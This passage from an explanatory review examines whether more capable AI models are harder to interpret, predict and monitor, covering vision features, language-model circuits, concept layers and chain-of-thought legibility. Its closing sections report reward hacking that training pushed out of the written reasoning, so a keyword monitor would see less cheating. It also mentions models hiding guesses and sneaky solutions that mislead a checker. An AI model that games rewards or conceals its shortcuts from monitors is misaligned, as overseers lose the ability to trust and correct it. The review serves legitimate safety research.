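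In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines gives gains of about 23 and 26 points, so the transformer improved more. But a network with a higher baseline also has less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 57.5% of the 40 points available to it, and the transformer gained 57% of 46.4 points, which is nearly equal. The order of the two networks therefore depends on the correction, and differences of a few points between networks in the 2023 results mean little. The lack of any large improvement over GoogLeNet is harder to attribute to the choice of correction.

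### Newer vision models

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image test with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. In both, people first studied nine images that activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image. In one task, they then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features mattered to the network's classifications and came from sparse autoencoders, which should reduce the effect of superposition.

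The study compared six vision transformers, of which two were trained on labelled images and four were foundation models. Foundation models learn from large collections of images without category labels so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. After quality checks, the study had about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a pointing score of 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot with average activation, and agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

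| Network | Learned from | Pointing score | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

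All four foundation models were harder to read than ViT-B, but these five networks are roughly the same size, so the difference reflects training rather than size. Only ViT-S and ViT-B allow a direct comparison of size, and ViT-B, the larger of the two, had the better pointing score and agreement. The test may also have favoured the networks trained on labels, since the images and the categories used to choose important features came from ImageNet, a standard source of such labels.

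People felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest pointing score and the lowest agreement. As in the earlier experiments on explanations, people's confidence did not reliably indicate how well they understood the model.

Colin and colleagues studied six networks, and their data are compatible with a substantial trade-off between a network's ability and its readability as well as with none. They conclude that there is no trade-off because none of their correlations between the two was significant, but with six networks a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in size to be significant. The correlations between readability and accuracy in classifying images ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and those for dividing an image into labelled regions ranged from −0.54 to −0.77. Only those for a third skill, telling which parts of an image belong to the same object, were near zero.

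Readability did correlate with locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in one part of an image (correlations of 0.82 to 0.99). People can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it is active in a small patch than when its activity is spread over a whole scene and they have to guess what the parts have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was easier to read than DINOv2.

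Training networks to have more local features is therefore worth trying, but the evidence that it would help is limited. The researchers measured locality from the same kind of heatmap that they showed to participants and used to score their clicks, so locality and the participants' scores are not independent. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on individual units within convolutional networks and found only weak correlations, between −0.24 and 0.14.

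### Circuits in language models

Some researchers try to read whole circuits instead of single features. Venkatesh looked for circuits in two families of language models, Pythia (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). For each task, Venkatesh disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took for the model to lose 80% of its performance. A low count means that the circuit is concentrated in a few places, which should make it easier to find. The table gives the counts for the small, medium and large model in each family.

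| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the "Mary and John" sentence | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the second task. Both families had tasks on which the count did not rise steadily with size, and the gap between the families was much larger than most differences within them. Venkatesh attributes the gap to how the attention heads are designed. Each head in Pythia has its own weights for selecting and copying information, while groups of six or seven heads in these Qwen2.5 models share some of those weights. Many current language models use similar sharing to save memory, so large models might be easier to study than people expect.

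The explanation is uncertain because the families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Disabling a shared part affects six or seven heads at once, so the two columns measure slightly different things.

The location of the circuits is also a reason for doubt. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Damage that early may garble the text for every later layer, in which case the head would be needed to process text in general rather than to recall facts. Venkatesh found that disabling heads elsewhere did not cause such damage, which shows that the first layer is special but not that it handles facts in particular. A better control would disable the same head and measure performance on unrelated tasks.

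Researchers also have to work out what a circuit does once they have found it. Venkatesh cites a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which the usual techniques still located the important components but the researchers only partly understood what those components represented.

### Building concepts into a language model

All the networks described so far in this section had already been trained when researchers tried to read them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, describes language models trained to use named concepts from the start. Guide Labs sells this approach, and its team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the work on sanity checks for saliency maps.

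Guide Labs first used language models to tag millions of pieces of text, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, which range from broad subjects such as politics to narrow technical topics. It labelled its training data with these concepts and inserted a layer near the end of the network that has to detect them. The score for each possible next token is then a sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

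The known concepts are the labelled ones. The unknown concepts are unnamed directions that the model learns on its own, and the remainder is whatever neither group captures. Because the parts add up exactly, a user can see how much a concept such as "Mediterranean cuisine" contributed to the word "olive", and can strengthen or weaken that concept to change the output.

Four measures track how well the concept layer works:

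| Measure | What it tests | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the model detects the labelled concepts in new text | Lower |
| Independence loss | Whether the known and unknown parts carry overlapping information | Lower |
| Concept contribution | How much of a prediction comes from known and unknown concepts instead of the remainder | Higher |
| Known concept alignment | Whether the tokens a concept promotes match its name, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5 | Higher |

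Guide Labs trained models using amounts of computing power that varied by a factor of a thousand. Some predicted the next token, as most language models do, and others filled in hidden tokens. In both kinds, all four measures improved as computing power increased.

Adding the concept layer made the models slightly worse at predicting text, but the difference did not grow with model size. The largest model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters, 4% of them in the concept layer. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because Steerling-8B also had less training than those models, the paired runs with and without the concept layer are better evidence of how the layer affects performance.

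### What the four measures leave out

Training directly rewards three of the four properties, and larger models usually get better at whatever training rewards. Improvement on those three is therefore unsurprising, though it does show that the method keeps working at larger scales. The fourth result is more interesting because nothing in the training directly rewarded linking a concept to particular words.

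Concept contribution can also be high when few of the reasons have names. Suppose the known concepts contribute 2 points to a token's score, the unknown concepts 7 and the remainder 1. The measure is

(2 + 7) / (2 + 7 + 1) = 0.9,

yet the concepts a person could look up account for only a fifth of the total. Anyone using this measure to judge readability should report the known part separately.

None of the four measures involves a person. Guide Labs ran a human study, but it tested the library of concepts, not the trained model. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw a list of words that appear unusually often in text labelled with that concept. They named the concept and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed one. The nine annotators gave 303 responses. They recognised a concept in 55% of these, were borderline in 27% and found the list incoherent in 17%.

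In a second stage, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. They rated the library's names about as high as names written by people, or higher, and rated both far above names taken from related concepts. The library therefore seems to describe its text well in most cases. The study doesn't show that the model uses "Mediterranean cuisine" to mean what a reader would, or that a reader who sees the concept could predict the next output.

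The concept layer also leaves most of the network unexplained. A user may learn that a concept contributed to a word without learning how the earlier layers determined that the concept was relevant. The developers say their guarantee covers specific questions about an output, not every part of the network.

### Why the vision and language results are compatible

Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from scale, and Guide Labs found a steady one, but they measured different things. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to work out what randomly chosen units responded to in vision networks trained only to classify or match images. Guide Labs trained language models to detect concepts that already had names, and most of its measures scored how well the models detected them. Scale may therefore improve readability in models trained for it without improving it in others.

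Guide Labs' measures can't show whether ordinary language models become harder to read as they grow, because those models have no concept layer to score. An experimenter could test this by training one design at several sizes on the same data, with and without built-in concepts. People would then take the same test on features from every model, using examples from the full range of activation, not only the strongest. Automated scores for internal features would be a weak substitute, since random networks can also score well on them.

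### Learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

A list of familiar concepts will not help explain a network that relies on ideas people have never named. Colin and colleagues suggest that the foundation models may have developed such features, which work well but make little sense to an observer. Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn such ideas, because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any person.

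In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that grandmasters might not know:

1. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that separated the continuations AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected.
2. They trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated each pattern, and kept the patterns that helped it choose the stronger version's moves in new positions.
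3. They dropped patterns that were already well represented in human games.
4. They gave four leading grandmasters positions to solve, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new positions that illustrated the same patterns.

All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final test than in the first. They had to work out the idea from the examples because nobody described it to them in words.

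With four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier positions in the last round. A second group that studied equally strong moves unrelated to the patterns would help separate these causes from the effect of learning the patterns. Finding AlphaZero's move also resembles forward simulation, and a grandmaster could pick the right move for a different reason than AlphaZero did.

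Even so, the study is encouraging because it suggests that a network can be stronger than every person and still contain ideas that some people can learn. It doesn't estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn. The second step deliberately kept the patterns that were easiest to teach, and the pupils were among the best players in the world.

### Models that teach their users

A language model can talk, so it might help teach people how it works. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would estimate what the user knows and use that to choose what to explain next, as a good tutor does. The user's questions would show the model what its explanations had failed to get across. The goal is for the user to understand the model better.

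The proposal is appealing if models come to know things nobody has thought to look for, because researchers who inspect a network usually need some idea of what they hope to find. But it depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may be less complete than an inspection, and that the approach is poorly suited to high-stakes safety work when the model might be deceptive. An honest model could also be wrong about itself. In the simulator experiments described earlier, explanations from a different model were almost as useful as the model's own.

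Such conversations are also hard to test. People who ask different questions get different explanations, so an experimenter can't show everyone the same one. A model designed to satisfy its user might also increase the user's confidence more than their understanding, as GPT-4's explanations did for Hong and Roth's volunteers.

A fair experiment could randomly assign people to talk with the model, read a transcript of someone else's conversation, or spend the same time studying examples of the model's behaviour. Everyone would then predict its answers to new questions without its help. If the people who had talked with it did no better than those who had read a transcript, adapting the explanation to each user would have added nothing measurable. Because a transcript is fixed, other researchers could also test the same explanation again.

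## Whether people can predict and follow more capable models

Most people who use a language model never look inside it and judge it by its answers, and sometimes by the reasoning it writes before answering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models do and what people know about how they do it "risks widening" as models grow, much as Horvitz and West warned in *Science*.

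Such warnings combine three claims about more capable models: their behavior is harder for people to predict, their reasoning is harder to read, and that reasoning is less faithful to what drives their answers. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, people might find a model easy to predict because it is nearly always right, yet be unable to follow its reasoning. Another model might write clear reasoning that leaves out the cause of its answer.

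### Choosing which questions to give a model

The users of a general-purpose model decide what to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that evaluators should take this choice into account. On an ordinary exam, a model's performance is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)),

where x is a question, f(x) is the model's answer, t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p(x) is the share of the exam that question x makes up. Every model takes the same exam. When people choose the questions, performance becomes

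Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)),

where h(x|f) is the share of use that people give to question x after getting to know model f. Performance can now suffer because people misjudge which questions the model can answer.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users know this. They give it only arithmetic problems, so it scores 100%. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Its users see it solve multivariable problems, assume it can solve single-variable ones too, and give it equal numbers of arithmetic, multivariable and single-variable problems. It scores ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 67%, even though it can solve every problem the first model can and more.

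The lower percentage doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. If they ask 30 questions in each subject, users of the second model get 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while users of the first get 30 right answers. The second model is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers everything another does and more, and neither is always right or always wrong. Under some pattern of use, the better model will score lower. The proof doesn't show how often people use models this way, so the researchers ran a survey.

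### What people expect after seeing one answer

Each person in the survey read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles.

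Most random pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. BERT predicted that people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

BERT predicted people better than much larger models did. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it would pick out the first 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4. The comparison was uneven, because BERT was trained on thousands of survey answers while GPT-4 was given only ten. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that a stronger language model is a better substitute for human subjects.

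People's expectations were sometimes reasonable but wrong. Llama-2 70B, for instance, correctly answered a puzzle about which positions the players in a football match had swapped, then failed an almost identical one. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher Hume thought morality was based on, but failed a simple question about which of two stories, one of them a stabbing, described something clearly morally wrong. In both cases, people who saw a right answer to the first question became more confident that the model would answer the second correctly.

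Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations would fit eight models. If b is the expected probability of a right answer, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

They averaged this over many questions and divided by the highest average possible, so perfect expectations would score 1. The number α sets how much mistakes matter. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, and a value of 99 suits someone who would want to be 99% sure it was right. The table shows four of the eight models, from the most to the least capable.

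| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best in the first column and worst in the last. The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

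The figures don't fully support that conclusion. In the last column, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average of 1 − b on those questions. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. A difference that small, calculated from 500 pairs of questions, could be due to chance. The survey asked about an unnamed model, so these percentages are BERT's predictions, not people's own estimates. The score is also divided by the highest possible average, so making fewer mistakes doesn't raise GPT-4's score.

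The figures do suggest something more modest, which is that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's failures than those of much weaker models.

### Mistakes on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared earlier and later models from three families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models failed more often on questions that people found harder, but even the strongest models got some easy ones wrong, so people could not rely on them even for easy questions. Earlier models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes.

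Both of these 2024 studies tested models that are now far behind the best, so they can't show how well people predict current ones. The simulation tests of self-explanations described earlier include newer models, but they mostly used language models rather than people to make the predictions.

In a simple test of a current model, the lender's loan officers could use a general-purpose assistant for a week, then look at 60 new tasks and say which they would hand over to it. The assistant would do all 60, and the experimenter would compare its accuracy on the chosen tasks with its accuracy on the full set.

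Suppose an older assistant gets 48 of the 60 tasks right (80%), including 34 of the 40 that the officers would hand over (85%), so their choices avoid some of its mistakes. A newer assistant gets 54 of the 60 right (90%), including 45 of the 50 they would hand over (also 90%). With the newer assistant, the officers would get more work done and encounter five mistakes instead of six, but they could no longer tell where it would fail. An experimenter who reported only accuracy on the chosen tasks would miss this change.

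The evidence that people find more capable models harder to predict is only suggestive so far. The 2024 results are about whether people can tell which answers will be wrong, and a model that is wrong less often may still be easier to predict overall.

### How to test whether people can follow written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before answering. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two measures of this text. Legibility is whether a person can follow it. Coverage is whether it contains all the steps someone would need to reach the model's answer. A grader scores each from 0 to 4.

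Suppose a user asks in English for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A model that writes out √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 and names the theorem scores 4 for both legibility and coverage. If it writes the same thing in German, it still scores 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because the user may not read German. A reply of "The answer is obviously 5" is perfectly legible but covers almost none of the reasoning.

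Neither measure tests faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require reading the model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. They grade only right answers to hard problems, reasoning that a model needs to write out the steps to solve them. On an easy problem, the text could be a justification that played no part in producing the answer. But their approach excludes wrong answers, which users most need to catch.

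The grader was itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check it, the researchers damaged good reasoning, for example by putting it into code, replacing words with nonsense or removing an important step, and the scores fell as they should. The grader then gave five reasoning models between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. It also found that Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes argued for one solution and then gave another.

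These high scores are only weak evidence that people could follow the reasoning, because no people read it. A capable grader model may fill in a missing step without marking it as missing, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability affects which steps it looks for. As developers use more capable models as graders, reasoning could score just as well while becoming harder for people to follow.

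### How training for right answers affects readers

An earlier experiment did include human readers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI language model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem several times in different ways. Late in training, much of its writing was unintelligible, though its answers were still right.

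The researchers showed people solutions that a model wrote at different stages of training and gave them 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. People could reliably judge solutions from before this training. They were slower and less accurate when judging later ones, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

Length may explain part of this result, since longer texts are harder to understand in 45 seconds. An experimenter could separate the effects of length and obscurity by setting the time limit in proportion to the number of words, or by giving people unlimited time and recording how long they take.

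To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a checker, a much smaller language model. Each round worked as follows:

1. Train the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. Train the main model in two roles. In the helpful role, reward right solutions that convince the checker. In the sneaky role, reward wrong solutions that convince it.
3. Add the new solutions to the checker's training data and start again with a fresh checker.

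In the most successful version, the reward depended on v, how much more convincing the checker found a solution than the model's average attempt at the same problem. A solution with v above zero earned v if it suited the role and −v if it didn't. Any other solution earned −1. For example, in the helpful role, a wrong solution with v = 0.3 earned −0.3, while a right solution that was less convincing than average earned −1. This gave the model a strong incentive to write solutions that the checker could follow.

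Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they could judge them about as well as the original model's solutions, even though the new model solved far more problems. The new model still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". People also found it harder to spot the flaws in later sneaky solutions, although the researchers warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

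The method worked with a smaller checker, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the main model's. When the checker's had used only a ten-thousandth as much, training with the method was unstable, and the solutions were poor and hard to read. With a checker as large as the main model, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A developer would therefore have to choose the checker's size by testing the results on people.

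The experiment shows that training against a weaker model can help hurried people check school mathematics. This training may not work for problems readers couldn't solve themselves, where a small checker and a person may have trouble with different steps. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish checking a solution from understanding how the model produced it. A model could write a proof that is easy to check but has little to do with how it found the answer.

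### Whether better models write less useful reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues followed one model through training, so their experiment can't show whether more capable models generally write less legible reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 open models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* by measuring how much each model's reasoning helped a weaker model. They cut each piece of reasoning off at many points and had a small language model finish the problem from each partial version. The score is the small model's average accuracy across the cut-off points. For example, if the small model solves 20% of the problems after reading a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the score is 52.5%.

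Researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning about competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help small models less, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, ranked 11th out of 12 for how much its reasoning helped.

The pattern is loose, though. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, at 70% each, were the most accurate models after two GPT-OSS models, yet they ranked first and third for helping the small models. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks for accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The published correlation has a narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, presumably because there were thousands of pieces of reasoning, but the comparison covers only 12 models.

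Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether reasoning scored well simply because it gave away the answer early. When they used only the reasoning before the answer appeared, the models ranked in much the same order. The order also stayed similar when they changed the small model.

People might rank the reasoning differently. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B, all among the five most helpful models, averaged about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem, with a lot of repetition. The upper figure is roughly 3,500 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read. A small language model can process all of that, but a person checking one answer probably wouldn't read it all.

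The two methods of scoring reasoning can also give conflicting results. Emmons and colleagues' grader gave GPT-OSS-120B 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, yet its reasoning was among the least useful to the small models. The researchers used different sets of problems, which may explain part of the gap. But a strong reader may also be able to use a brief argument that a weak reader cannot follow, so a readability score means little without a description of the reader.

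People who use the leading commercial models often can't read a model's reasoning, because the companies provide only a summary. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash for this reason. A summary can be clear even if the reasoning was unclear or the summary omits important parts of it.

There is good evidence that training a model with rewards only for right answers can make its reasoning harder for people to read. The evidence that reasoning generally becomes harder to read as models improve is weak, and the comparison across models involved no human readers.

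### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

A model's written reasoning can remain easy to read after the most important part has disappeared. Google described an example in October 2026, after examining a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high grade by taking a shortcut its developers did not intend. If such pressure discourages talk of shortcuts, a model can respond by taking fewer of them or by taking them without mentioning them.

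The account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes on the forum LessWrong. The main measure was

silent share = shortcuts taken without mention / all shortcuts taken.

The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for those words would have thought it was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more.

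In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the change. However, it was a single small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. The silent share also depends on how well researchers can recognise a shortcut from the solution alone.

A legibility score would probably not have revealed the problem, because the remaining sentences could all have been clear. A coverage score might have, if the grader had noticed that the written steps did not lead to the solution. Researchers could test for the problem more directly by planting a shortcut, as they do to check feature attributions, and counting how often the shortcut appears in the model's reasoning when the model takes it.

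Google's result is good evidence that training can make written reasoning less faithful, but the study followed only one model under one kind of pressure, so it is not evidence that greater capability has the same effect. Researchers could test whether it does by giving the same planted shortcuts to models of different sizes with the same kind of training.

A change in design could also affect how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step sequence typical of reasoning models. If models write down less of their reasoning, their text may be shorter and easier to read, but people may learn less from it about how the models reached their answers.
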